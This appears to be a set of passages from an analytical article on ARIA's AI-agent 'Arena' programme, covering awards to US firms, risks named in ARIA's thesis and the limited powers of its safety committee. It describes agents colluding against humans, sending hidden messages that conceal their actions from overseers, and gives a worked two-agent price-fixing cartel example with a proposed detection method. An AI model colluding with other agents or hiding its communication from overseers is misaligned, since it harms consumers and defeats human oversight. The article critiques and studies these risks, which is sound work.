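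*Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers's joint investigation with the Guardian, reports that Labour MP Chi Onwurah questioned how awards to US firms meet ARIA's duty to benefit the UK. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams and that its contracts bring the benefits back to Britain. Its choice of a San Francisco company for the Arena will probably raise the same question.

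The risks described in ARIA's thesis are harder to deal with than the conflicts of interest. ARIA warns that teaching agents cryptography may help them to "collude and cartelise against humans". Yet it also lists sending hidden messages that conceal what agents are doing from the people overseeing them as one of the abilities that make agents valuable partners.

A cartel could easily form in a small economy. Say two agents sell coffee that costs them £1 a cup. At £2 they sell 50 cups each and make £50 each. If they agree to charge £3 and lose 20 customers between them, they sell 40 cups each and make £80 each. Neither has leaked any data, so unless the rules count price-fixing as a breach, the agents would gain utility without any loss of security.

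The Arena's operators could investigate this much better than a regulator can in a real town. They could replace one seller with the baseline agent, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the price falls back to £2. They could also repeat the swap as often as they liked and read the messages the sellers had exchanged.

ARIA also worries about leaks from early agents, new forms of surveillance and unequal access. It acknowledges that some researchers think AI systems should advise people and never act for them, but responds that AI agents are coming anyway and need secure ways to deal with one another. That is a good reason to build defences and test them where mistakes do little damage, but a much weaker reason to fund better ways of hiding messages, since these would mainly help agents that have something to conceal.

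The tender promised a Safety Oversight Committee that can give independent opinions on rule changes, vulnerability disclosure, and challenges that might teach agents harmful skills. It did not give the committee the power to stop a challenge, whereas a test director can end an autonomous aircraft's flight at any moment.
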